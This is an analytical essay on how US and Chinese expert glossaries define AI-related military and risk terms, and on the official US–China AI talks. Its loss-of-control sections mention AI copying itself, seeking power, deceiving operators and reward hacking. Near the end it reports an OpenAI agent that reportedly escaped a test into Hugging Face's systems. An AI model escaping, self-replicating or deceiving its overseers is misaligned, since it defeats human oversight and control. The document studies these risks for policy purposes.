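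The answer for a munition also depends on who chooses the target. If a pilot locks a missile on to one particular ship and then cannot recall it, the Pentagon treats the missile as semi-autonomous, so it falls outside the American definition of an autonomous weapon. The American glossary uses "semi-autonomous" in a heading but doesn't define it. The directive does, and its definition also allows the operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks scatter before a drone swarm arrives, a case raised in Just Security, it's unclear whether the drones may hunt for them individually and still count as semi-autonomous.

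An ordinary landmine has four of the five Chinese features, lacking only evolution. It can kill, it works without human control, usually nobody can switch it off, and it doesn't distinguish between a soldier and a child. The American directive excludes mines, which its definition might otherwise seem to cover, as well as autonomous cyber capabilities. The American team quoted the definition without these exclusions.

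It is unclear whether a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable. In the English edition of the Chinese glossary, unacceptable weapons "should meet, but not be limited to" the five features, and the Chinese-language edition has the same construction (应满足但不限于). This could mean that a weapon must have all five and may have others, or that the list is open and a weapon could be unacceptable for some other reason.

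The working paper has similar wording, but its next paragraph proposes a legal ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics". The Chinese team left that paragraph out. *China's position on autonomous weapons* also supports the strict reading, quoting a scholarly article that describes an earlier Chinese version from 2018 as a "somewhat narrow definition" with five "essential" features. China's proposed ban therefore most likely requires all five. It would then prohibit very little that an army would want to build, since few commanders would ask for a weapon that attacks indiscriminately and never stops. A government could also exempt a weapon by adding a way to switch it off.

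If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, China's two categories leave a gap. An acceptable weapon always remains under human control. The ship's gun meets this condition, but the radar hunter and the swarm do not, because nobody can stop them. They also lack at least one of the five features, so they fall into neither category.

Translation affects this boundary too. The Chinese edition requires that humans be able to halt an acceptable weapon at any time (可随时中止其运行). The English edition requires only that the weapon "allow human intervention at any time", so a munition that an operator could redirect but not call off would be acceptable only under the English wording.

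The two definitions also have different purposes. The Pentagon uses its definition to decide which weapons need special review. Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fields it, although supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against incoming attacks are exempt. The swarm would be hard to approve because the directive also requires a weapon to behave as expected and to stop or consult its operator if it cannot stay within its commander's intended limits. China's five features instead describe weapons that no state should have, which helps explain why the American category is much larger.

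If the two countries agreed to tell each other before deploying "autonomous weapons" in the Taiwan Strait, an American officer using the American glossary would report all three weapons. A Chinese officer looking for a definition in the Chinese glossary would find only the five features and might report none. Washington would suspect that Beijing was hiding something, even though each government had followed its own glossary.

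### What the parallel format gained and lost

The parallel format was fast, and the teams published 26 headings six months after discussing the first six. It also let them include contested terms, whereas neither P5 edition defined "no first use". The Chinese team could say that a phrase was foreign to its military and that national interest limits transparency. In a consensus text, the Americans would have objected to the clause about transparency, and removing it would have hidden a difference they needed to know about.

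Both teams were less candid about autonomous weapons, the most sensitive subject. The Chinese team repeated its government's argument and avoided a general definition. A shared text would have required one, or at least a note that the teams could not agree. The American team did not mention that its government's definition leaves out mines and cyber weapons.

The format also removed a check on errors. When drafters have to agree on one definition, the other side reads each line closely and asks what it covers. This is slow, and the errors in the P5 glossary show that it does not always work, but it would almost certainly have caught the inclusion of servers under "swarm". The two teams also published no joint commentary, so readers are not told that the swarm entries differ by accident and the transparency entries on purpose.

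A short list of agreed test cases would have helped. The teams could have kept their separate definitions and recorded whether each definition covered the ship's gun, the radar-hunting weapon and the swarm. This would have shown whether China's definition requires all five features.

One practical advantage is that each team can change its own entries without asking the other, and the American team may soon need to. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The American glossary still quotes the 2023 version. If the Pentagon changes its definition, the American team can replace its entry the same day, but Chinese officials who learned the old wording would have to notice the change for themselves.

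## The AI risk terms of 2025 and 2026

The 2024 glossaries covered weapons in detail but had no entries for catastrophe or for losing control of an AI system. The two teams took up these subjects at the twelfth round of their dialogue, in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they put forward 20 terms related to AI risk and exchanged definitions for nine:

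- catastrophic risk and existential risk
- AI controllability and AI governability
- intentional and unintentional escalation
- out of control AI-powered military crisis
- strategic stability
- dual-use technology

The Brookings Institution added the American definitions to its glossary on 15 March, and Tsinghua released the Chinese ones a week later. Both sides published an entry for "loss of control" (失控) on 20 January 2026. The American glossary does not list the other eleven terms from Munich, so it is unclear whether "loss of control" was one of them.

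Tsinghua released its nine definitions as a downloadable file, and the web pages announcing the file don't include them. Searches found no copy of the file, so the nine terms cannot be compared entry by entry. Other Chinese writing shows roughly how Chinese experts use some of the terms, but not how the Tsinghua team worded its definitions.

The American team borrowed less than it had in 2024. It gave no source for four of its ten new definitions: controllability, loss of control, military crisis and strategic stability.

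### Catastrophic and existential risk

Under the American team's definition of catastrophic risk, an event is catastrophic if it would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's people or immediately make at least half of the nation's infrastructure or liveable environment unusable, even briefly. For existential risk, the team applied the same percentages to the whole world.

| Population | 20% of it | Category |
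|---|---|---|
| United States, about 340 million | 68 million | Catastrophic |
| China, about 1.4 billion | 280 million | Catastrophic |
| World, about 8.2 billion | 1.6 billion | Existential |

These thresholds are very high. The Second World War killed about 27 million Soviet citizens, or roughly one in seven, so the deaths alone would not have qualified as a catastrophe for the Soviet Union. An event that killed everyone in China would not meet the population test for existential risk, because China has only about 17% of the world's people. But in Tuvalu, permanent harm to 2,000 of the roughly 10,000 inhabitants would qualify as a catastrophe.

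The percentages come from Cold War nuclear planning. The team's footnote cites *How Much Is Enough?*, a book by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith on American defence planning from 1961 to 1969. In those years the Pentagon wanted to be certain it could destroy between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, even after a Soviet surprise attack. Planners thought the prospect of such losses would deter Moscow, and calculated that a larger force would add little because each extra warhead would have a less valuable target. The figures therefore helped planners decide how many weapons to buy, and were never meant to mark the point at which a disaster becomes a catastrophe.

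The team also changed what the percentages measure, from the planners' deaths and destroyed industry to "permanent harm". The glossary does not define that term, so a reader cannot tell whether a lost limb or a lost livelihood qualifies.

The infrastructure test is far easier to meet because the damage can be temporary. On 28 April 2025, a blackout cut power to most of mainland Spain and Portugal for much of a day, stopping trains and disrupting telephone networks. Few people died, but the blackout arguably made half of each country's infrastructure unusable, which would make it catastrophic by the American definition. A similar failure that disabled half the world's infrastructure for an afternoon would count as existential.

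Existential risk usually means something much worse. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines it as human extinction, and RAND (2024) used the term the same way in an assessment that the US government commissioned under the Act. Philosophers often include outcomes that humanity survives but can never recover from. Under either definition, the loss has to be permanent for humanity as a whole. An event that harmed 1.6 billion people would leave about 6.6 billion unharmed, roughly the world's population in 2005.

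The American definition also leaves out a scenario that worries many AI researchers, in which AI systems permanently take over human affairs without injuring anyone or breaking anything. Many philosophers would call that existential, but it would meet neither test in the glossary.

The American team had said it would draw on government publications where possible and appropriate. Congress had defined the term, and it is hard to see why a figure for sizing a nuclear arsenal was more appropriate than that definition.

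California uses "catastrophic risk" for far smaller events. Its law on advanced AI models, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
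- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The glossary's figure for the United States, 68 million people, is over a million times higher than California's 50. Some difference is reasonable, because California wanted companies to prepare for dangers early, while the Brookings scholars were discussing threats to whole nations. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, treats those definitions as choices that depend on context, and the same is true of definitions of risk. But a Chinese official who had learned the term from the glossary would badly misunderstand an American company's warning of a "catastrophic risk" under California law.

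### Controllability, escalation and strategic stability

Controllability at least has a Chinese entry, from 2024, for comparison. That entry includes the power to suspend or terminate an AI system. The American definition of 2025 is the ability to "understand, regulate, and manage" a system's decision-making and output, and it doesn't mention stopping the system. The Americans put that under governability, a term they took from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Governability includes the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Chinese term therefore covers some of what the Americans divided between two terms.

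The American definition is also stricter because it requires people to understand how a system makes decisions. If engineers can shut down the neural network that runs a power grid but cannot explain its decisions, the network is controllable under the Chinese definition but not under the American one. Researchers still understand only part of how large neural networks reach their outputs, so a strict reader of the American definition would call most advanced AI uncontrollable, which the American team probably didn't intend.

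The two American entries on escalation are adapted from a 2024 RAND primer for military planners. Both describe a state crossing a threshold that matters to at least one participant, either directly or by provoking a response. They differ in whether the state intended this.

"Unintentional escalation" covers two kinds of mistake that strategists often separate. In accidental escalation, a state does something it didn't intend, as when its drone misidentifies a ship and fires on it. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts as it intended but fails to foresee how its rival will interpret the action. Better testing of the drone would help prevent accidental escalation, but preventing inadvertent escalation requires governments to tell each other what they consider significant.

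Chinese experts also worry about inadvertent escalation. APLN's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* describes how a cyberattack on satellite ground stations could damage nuclear command and control and lead to unintended escalation, with AI shortening the time available in a crisis. The attacker might have wanted only to disrupt conventional forces that used the same satellites. This would fit the American definition well, so the two sides may largely agree on what escalation means.

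The American team's term "out of control AI-powered military crisis" covers two kinds of crisis. In the first, a flaw in an AI-powered military system sets off a technological chain reaction that governments cannot stop quickly, or at all. In the second, a government uses such a system, intentionally or not. Governments then have little confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will escalate the crisis, or whether a rival is escalating deliberately.

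Under the second route, the crisis is out of control, but the AI need not malfunction or escape anyone's orders. Governments must also know that they are unsure, so this part of the definition excludes a particularly dangerous case, in which both governments are confident about each other's intentions and both are wrong.

The American team defined strategic stability as an "impermanent condition" in which neither side has a rational incentive to begin using military force against the other. Including the term was an advance on the P5 glossary, which did not define it in either edition. The definition is broader than the usual nuclear one because it covers any military force. Under this definition, if one side could gain by seizing an uninhabited reef, the relationship would be unstable even if a nuclear attack would be suicidal for both.

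The American definition is narrower than some Chinese usage in another respect. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), two scholars in Shanghai, divide the effects of American military AI on strategic stability into effects on crisis stability and on arms-race stability. They worry that AI could undermine the first by encouraging a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and the second through a race to build AI weapons, greater secrecy and technology that becomes harder to control. An expensive arms race in which neither side had any reason to attack would be stable by the American definition but not by theirs. Chinese and American officials could therefore agree to "preserve strategic stability" but disagree about whether a new weapons programme threatened it.

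The American entry also contains little about accidents. AI might start a fight that neither government had any incentive to start, even though their relationship had been strategically stable until then.

The American definition of "dual-use technology", from a government web page on export controls, covers anything with both civil and military uses. Nearly every capable AI model fits this definition, since the same model can summarise medical records or intelligence reports. The term therefore does little to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones.

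### Two definitions of "loss of control"

Li Qiang, a military lawyer at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the Chinese entry on loss of control in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The English text begins by acknowledging that Chinese literature has "no established definition" of the term for AI. The Chinese text states more bluntly that no definition exists yet, although it later quotes one from a white paper on AI agents. The American team also cited no established definition, but it didn't mention the lack of one.

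Li Qiang therefore started from the ordinary meaning of control and treated 失控 as its opposite. He identified two dimensions, one in which a thing stops working according to set rules or human wishes, and another in which people lose the ability to operate and manage it.

For AI in particular, Li Qiang turned to the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese authorities published in September 2025 to update the 2024 version. China Daily reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlighted the framework for its guidance on classifying and countering risks. He quotes a scenario in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, obtains outside resources, copies itself and becomes self-aware, then seeks power and competes with humanity for control. The passage's heading uses 脱离人类控制, "breaking away from human control", rather than 失控. The phrase sounds more like an escape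 than a malfunction.

His own definition is much broader than that scenario:

| | Chinese definition | American definition |
|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | The system does not operate according to the objectives humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee and intervene in its operation | Humans are unable to direct or oversee the system |
| Causes or features mentioned | In the framework's scenario: outside resources, self-replication, self-awareness, power-seeking | Misalignment, deception, self-improvement, self-replication |

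The American list begins with "including", so other causes also count. "Misalignment" means that the system's goals differ from those its makers intended. In the American definition, misalignment is one possible cause of losing control. But under the first part of the Chinese definition, a system that pursues the wrong goal is already out of control, even if someone can switch it off.

The consequences are easiest to see in particular cases:

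| Case | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| A warehouse robot misreads a label and packs the wrong box, and a worker stops it | No | Yes |
| An air-defence system follows its program but acts too fast for its crew to follow or stop | Yes | Yes |
| A model copies itself to outside servers and hides this from its operators | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers can watch everything a system does but cannot change or stop it | Unclear | Yes |
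| A chatbot with no rule against it helps an extremist to design a weapon | No | Yes, as a listed type |

The first case shows how broad the Chinese definition is. Read literally, it covers every software bug, because a program with a bug does not do what people intended. Li Qiang surely did not mean to include packing errors, but his general definition does not exclude them. Neither side's definition requires a minimum harm or duration, so a loss of control could last two seconds and hurt nobody.

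The fourth case depends on the word "or" in the English definition. English speakers normally take "unable to direct or oversee" to mean that people can do neither, in which case engineers who can still watch the system have not lost control. But a lawyer could argue that losing either ability is enough. The Chinese definition requires effective oversight and intervention (监督和干预), so engineers who can only watch do not meet that requirement.

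The Chinese word 有效 ("effective") is an advantage when an AI system deceives people, because an operator who reads the system's false reports is overseeing it in some sense, but not effectively. The American team covers this case by naming deception as a possible cause, which works if the reader accepts that a deceived overseer is unable to oversee.

The framework's idea of self-awareness is less helpful. Engineers can check whether a model has copied itself to another server, but they have no accepted test for whether it is self-aware. Li Qiang sensibly left self-awareness out of his definition.

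He then listed two types of loss of control. The first, from the white paper, occurs when an AI agent departs from its set behaviour and produces "unpredictable physical consequences". An agent that emptied a bank's accounts would probably not fit this type, though it would still meet his general definition. The second type concerns weapons knowledge and differs much more from American usage.

The Chinese entry includes sources and commentary, so it gives an outsider more information than the single American sentence. Xu (2025) reported in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* that Dong Ting of CISS, at a public Brookings event a month before the Munich round, spoke about understanding why the two countries define things differently. The Chinese entry partly explains this, but the American team gave neither a source nor a reason for its wording.

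### Overall and effective control

Li Qiang also suggested borrowing two tests of control from international law. Courts use them to decide when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group outside its own forces.

A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" is stricter and, as Li Qiang describes it, requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. He proposed replacing the armed group with "the AI system" in both tests.

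Under the overall control test, a navy that supplies a drone swarm and plans its mission controls the swarm, even if the drones choose their own targets. Under Li Qiang's version of effective control, the navy controls only the strikes it directly ordered. Every autonomous weapon would then be partly out of control once it started choosing targets, which would make the term useless for identifying failures. Li Qiang did not choose between the two tests.

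The legal purpose of the tests creates another problem. The International Court of Justice applied effective control in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States for supporting the Contra rebels. The court held the United States responsible for its own actions, but not for the rebels' violations of the laws of war, because there was not enough evidence that the United States controlled the operations in which they occurred. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted the looser test of overall control in 1999.

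In these cases, a lack of control helps the state avoid responsibility. If the same rule applied to AI, a government could argue that it had lost control of its weapon and therefore owed nothing for the damage. That may be acceptable when the damage was done by a rebel commander who made his own decisions and can stand trial, but not when it was done by a drone. The argument would also conflict with the Chinese team's 2024 entry on controllability, under which humans bear ultimate responsibility.

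Li Qiang did not draw this conclusion and probably wanted only a vocabulary for different degrees of control. His definition does not provide one, since under it a system either operates as intended or does not, but a small chart at the end of his report places control on a scale between "loss of control" and "absolute control". The scale is slightly less clear in the English text, which uses the word "threshold" where the Chinese refers only to falling short of control.

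### Weapons knowledge and the word 失控

Li Qiang's second type, which he took from Framework 2.0, is loss of control over the knowledge and capabilities needed for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. AI models learn from very broad collections of text, some of which contain the basic theory behind such weapons. Extremists and terrorists could use the models, together with tools that look up further information, to learn how to make and use the weapons, and existing controls would then fail.

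The English edition contains a mistake here. It warns that "without insufficient management" extremists may acquire the knowledge, which literally means that they may acquire it when management is sufficient. The Chinese, 如不能有效管控, means "if this cannot be effectively controlled". Most readers would guess the intended meaning, but anyone who copied the sentence into an agreement would reverse the condition.

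The translation "management" also loses part of the meaning of 管控, which covers both managing and controlling and shares the character 控 with 失控 ("out of control"). In Chinese, it is therefore clear why the entry belongs under this heading. Dangerous knowledge is out of control when the authorities no longer control it, even if the AI itself is working perfectly.

Americans normally call this misuse. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, an American participant in the dialogue, described both countries' concern about AI capabilities "falling into the hands of non-state actors for malicious use", including for biological weapons. In a 2026 report on US–China AI talks, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, uses "loss of control" to mean humans losing control of the most advanced models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*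 (2025) also treats loss of control as separate from the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

Chinese experts also have an ordinary word for misuse, 滥用, and they use it for this danger, so the two countries do not necessarily divide up AI risk differently. Tsinghua CISS put the word in the title of a March 2026 report on non-state actors, which followed talks with Brookings in Munich that February. In one chapter, Xiao Qian of CISS lists weapons of mass destruction among the main areas in which such groups could misuse AI. She describes a RAND study in which three AI models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The models did what the user asked, so this was 滥用 in her account, although it would also fit the weapons entry under 失控.

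Li Qiang, who contributed to the same report, also used 滥用 for terrorists' use of AI, about two months after his entry on 失控 appeared. Even that entry includes tighter rules on the end use of AI, to prevent its misuse, among the measures against loss of control. The broad meaning of 失控 therefore seems to come mainly from the framework he was quoting, and does not show that Chinese experts fail to distinguish terrorists' use of AI from AI that obeys no one.

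The boundary can also blur in the other direction. In the March report, Li Qiang lists "reward cheating" (奖励作弊) among the ways to misuse AI agents. English-speaking researchers usually say "reward hacking" when an AI system, by itself, finds a way to score well without doing its task properly, and they would call this misalignment, not misuse. He may have meant that an attacker could exploit the flaw, but he didn't explain.

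Xiao thinks there is a more serious disagreement over whether to assess risks by people's intentions or by the effects on the whole system. The two terms fit this disagreement fairly well, since "misuse" directs attention to a person with bad intentions, while 失控 can describe a failure of control whoever caused it. Xiao connects the disagreement with a shift in Western policy from AI safety to AI security, which she thinks has made cooperation harder. The shift is hard to see in her Chinese text, because 安全 covers both words. In her example, Britain's institute is called 人工智能安全研究所 both before and after its renaming, and only the English name in brackets shows the change.

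Differences like these could also serve national interests. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argued that defining AI risk had become an area of international competition, with countries and companies promoting accounts that suit them. She preferred to see this as part of learning to handle an uncertain technology. That view fits 失控 better, since Beijing gains nothing obvious from the broad meaning and Chinese experts do not use it consistently.

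The English translation also introduces a few differences. The Chinese text calls for preventing 失控风险 ("risks of loss of control") that threaten human survival. The English translates this as "uncontrolled risks", so an English reader could miss that the term refers to loss of control. The English also says developers "will be required" to test their models regularly, but the Chinese text has no word for "required".

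In the Chinese text, those tests are meant to find out whether a model might pose a risk of 技术失控, or "technical loss of control". The English edition omits "technical". That qualifier would have distinguished a model escaping human direction from weapons knowledge reaching terrorists, and Chinese experts could use it while keeping the broader meaning of 失控.

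## From expert glossaries to official US–China talks on AI

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, three months before the Brookings and Tsinghua teams published their first glossaries. The two governments have since agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons and promised to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. People involved in the Track II dialogue have claimed some credit for the nuclear principle. The dialogue may well have helped, but there is little evidence that the glossaries did.

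### From California to Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open the talks when they met in California in November 2023, but their governments described the agreement differently. According to Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, the White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI, while China's official news agency listed a government dialogue on AI only as one area for more cooperation. The commentary, written before the talks began, warned that "AI" had no specific meaning in many meetings between the two countries and could refer to self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, face-swapping apps or ChatGPT. It said that unless officials chose a few narrow subjects, they risked creating another forum for the "ritual airing of grievances".

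The Geneva meeting partly confirmed this. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry, and there was no joint statement. Sun Chenghao of CISS viewed the meeting more favorably. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), he wrote that it had made AI a "standing item" in official dialogue. That seems generous, given that his colleague Xiao Qian pointed out in Foreign Policy in August 2026 that the two governments had gone more than two years without another official conversation on the subject.

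### The nuclear statement of November 2024

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sun paraphrases this as a consensus that nuclear weapons are "always under human control", which is broader. Suppose a program reads radar data, wrongly reports an attack and advises a president to fire back within minutes. If the president makes the decision, it still complies with the Lima wording, even though no human checked the warning. American policy was already stricter. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out.

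Eight weeks after Lima, participants in the Track II dialogue discussed its origins at a public webinar, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said that keeping humans in control of nuclear launches had emerged as an area of agreement in the dialogue, and that he was proud the two presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, went further, saying the progress on human control "came from the publication of a common glossary".

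The dates allow both claims, but they suit Kahl's better:

| Date | Experts | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | The Brookings–CISS dialogue begins | |
| October 2022 | | The Pentagon promises to keep a human in the loop on nuclear use |
| September 2023 | Dong Ting of CISS joins the dialogue's working group on terminology | |
| November 2023 | | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI |
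| Before May 2024 | The Brookings commentary proposes a common understanding that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions | |
| May 2024 | | Geneva talks; a State Department official urges China and Russia to promise human control of nuclear use |
| 30 August 2024 | Both teams publish glossaries | |
| 16 November 2024 | | Lima statement |

Forrest offered only the order of events as evidence. An official could easily have read the glossaries in the 78 days before Lima, but the idea was older than the glossaries, and none of their 26 headings concerns nuclear weapons. The nearest is "meaningful human control", a phrase the presidents did not use.

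Kahl's claim is harder to dismiss because the dialogue had dealt with the subject directly. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the dialogue's war games, said her team's first attempt at scenarios included AI and nuclear use. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had suffered the accident, and at in-person meetings Americans and Chinese played on the same team. In her view, this let them discuss subjects that would otherwise have been too sensitive.

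The teams also exchanged memos on how AI systems can fail. According to Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, this mattered because each side might otherwise assume that the other did not understand the dangers and would rush unsafe systems into service. That assumption would give each side a reason to do the same. Chinese experts who had studied these failures would have been well placed to explain to their own officials why a promise of human control was worth making.

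However, the dialogue isn't needed to explain the American half of the statement. The United States had held that position since 2022, when Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy, so the idea may have passed from the government into the dialogue rather than the reverse. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. Sun proposes asking both countries and Russia to adopt the principle, but only Russia still needs persuading. It is less clear why China agreed in November 2024, and nobody at the webinar said how that decision came about. Most likely the dialogue made an existing American proposal more familiar in Beijing, which would have been useful but much less significant than originating the statement.

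### What the glossary did for the people who wrote it

The glossary seems to have mattered more inside the dialogue. Dong said that work on terms gave the two teams "conceptual meeting points" when more substantive exchanges were becoming difficult, much as the P5 glossary had for the five nuclear powers. Xiao told the webinar that the 2022 P5 edition had encouraged her team, because if five governments could agree on such sensitive terms after ten years, China and the United States could perhaps do something similar. The two teams then departed from the P5's method by choosing parallel definitions.

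The teams had also played out some of the dangers before they defined them. Schneider described games about inadvertent escalation after an AI-enabled mistake in a conventional war. A month after the webinar, the teams exchanged definitions of "unintentional escalation" and "out of control AI-powered military crisis". An American who had attended those games would already know the purpose of the second, rather clumsy phrase, which is harder to work out from the published glossary alone.

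Xiao's article in Foreign Policy describes almost the same crisis. An AI system fails, neighbouring or rival states mistake the failure for an attack, and a government with little time and poor information retaliates. She writes of "unintended escalation" rather than using the glossary's name for the crisis. She would organise the official talks by the International AI Safety Report's three categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. Her choice is understandable, since a glossary doesn't suit a magazine article and more than a hundred experts back the report. But if Xiao, a leading member of the Chinese team, doesn't propose the glossary as a starting point for officials, they probably haven't adopted it on their own.

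### A new government dialogue

Official interest in cooperation continued after Donald Trump returned to office. Sun reports that after the leaders met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would pursue cooperation on AI, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a government dialogue. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that a first exchange had taken place during a round of trade talks in the United States. The official texts contain none of the experts' wording, perhaps partly because trade officials would have found little about commercial models in the largely military AI glossaries.

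Xi was in Washington on a state visit that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries would hold the next round of talks in November and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The new channel depends on what counts as an "incident", but neither country's glossary has a heading for the word. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models. But anyone can download some Chinese models and run them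 outside China. If a criminal in Ohio used one to attack a hospital, Beijing might not know about the attack, and might not consider it an incident involving "its" model.

### One dialogue with two names

The two governments used different names for the technology in their official texts, both of which are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text uses "AI" in both places. The texts also differ slightly on the date of the next exchange, which the Americans expected "by" November and the Chinese "in" November.

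CBS News reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". When the Chinese broadcaster CCTV asked the Foreign Ministry about this, a spokesperson replied that China respected the American wording (尊重美方的提法) and that all parties could discuss the matter further and seek consensus. The spokesperson was polite about the term but did not adopt it.

Three days later Trump ordered federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their statements, reports and other non-statutory documents. Guan (2026), in *观察｜从特朗普给AI改名说起*, a commentary in China Youth Daily, treats the order as a bid for the power to define the technology and a way to play down its risks. Guan is guessing at the motives, but is right that researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

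The new name changes nothing if everyone reads "SI" as the American government's word for AI, but a translation could mislead. If an interpreter renders "SI incident" literally, as an incident involving 超级智能, a Chinese specialist could take it in the older sense of a hypothetical machine that outthinks everyone, and conclude that the channel doesn't cover today's chatbots and drones. American officials also lose their ordinary word for that hypothetical system. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence with great interest in Shenzhen in November, without going into a definition. It is unclear from that account whether they meant existing AI or the hypothetical kind.

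The confusion is related to a real difference between the experts. At the 2025 webinar, the moderator, Ryan Hass, said Chinese participants were more sceptical about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities in every area. Dong agreed that there was a gap and attributed it to a Chinese view of intelligence as endless learning from experience. The gap may have narrowed since then. Xiao notes that the heads of two leading Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, have recently discussed such systems in public.

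### Human involvement in military decisions

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November may have produced an important extension of the Lima principle. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three descriptions of it that Bessent gave in one television interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

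These are three different rules. A captain might take a warship into a contested strait, where the ship's gun detects and shoots down a missile by itself. Under Bessent's first wording, a human should have taken part in the decision to fire. His second wording depends on whether shooting down one missile is a "major" action. Under his last, the captain's decision to enter the strait would probably be enough.

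Sun had suggested in June that the two countries extend the nuclear principle to other strategic systems, and that Track II experts begin with the principle's "definition and scope". If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders extended the principle before anyone had defined it in public. The glossaries could be most useful to officials here, because an official who had read the two teams' conflicting entries on human control would at least know to ask what "involved" requires.

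### What the talks should define first

The clearest call for official definitions has come from the Chinese side. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the two governments begin by defining "major risk" (重大风险) and agreeing which model behaviours count as "serious loss of control" (严重失控). It argues that later coordination is impossible without a shared definition of major risk. It then calls for rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and with what consequences if it fails to report them.

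The commentary attributes the plan to discuss concrete issues in November to people connected with the Chinese negotiating team, though the list of subjects may be the commentary's own. It also draws on conversations with core participants in US–China Track II talks. Those conversations are the best available sign of a path from the experts' vocabulary to the official agenda, but a weak one, because Chinese officials and researchers used 失控 (loss of control) before the glossary had an entry for it, and the commentary cites no glossary. The commentary's word "serious" also implies degrees of lost control, which neither team's definition provides.

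Xiao would start instead with misuse by terrorists and criminals, which she considers the most promising subject for early agreement. She suggests a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI, along with a list of infrastructure that both sides would protect. A list of forbidden acts is probably easier to agree on than a general definition of misuse. For emergencies, she would begin with designated contact points in each government and build more formal procedures later. Contact points would let an official call a counterpart about an event that fits no agreed category. One of Xiao's examples is an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Engineers contained it with help from a Chinese model. In such a case, it would make sense for the two governments to talk before debating whether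 the event was "serious".

But contact points alone leave each government free to decide that an event was not worth a call. Yuyuan Tantian makes the good point that nobody will learn how the risks develop without a record of reported cases. The two approaches are compatible if officials open the line first and use the early calls to work out their definitions.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, wants the talks to turn next to what developers must do before releasing a system. The governments would then have to agree on what developers must test for, but they could leave aside the harder question of when a failure becomes an international incident.

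American officials have said more in public about warnings than about definitions. According to the Russian agency Sputnik, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that the dialogue should protect both countries from AI's risks and prevent misunderstandings. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) gave a more self-interested reason, that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Detailed talks about terms could also provide such insight, since a government that explains what it regards as a serious failure reveals what worries it. Chinese negotiators may be less forthcoming for the same reason.

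### Reasons to expect little

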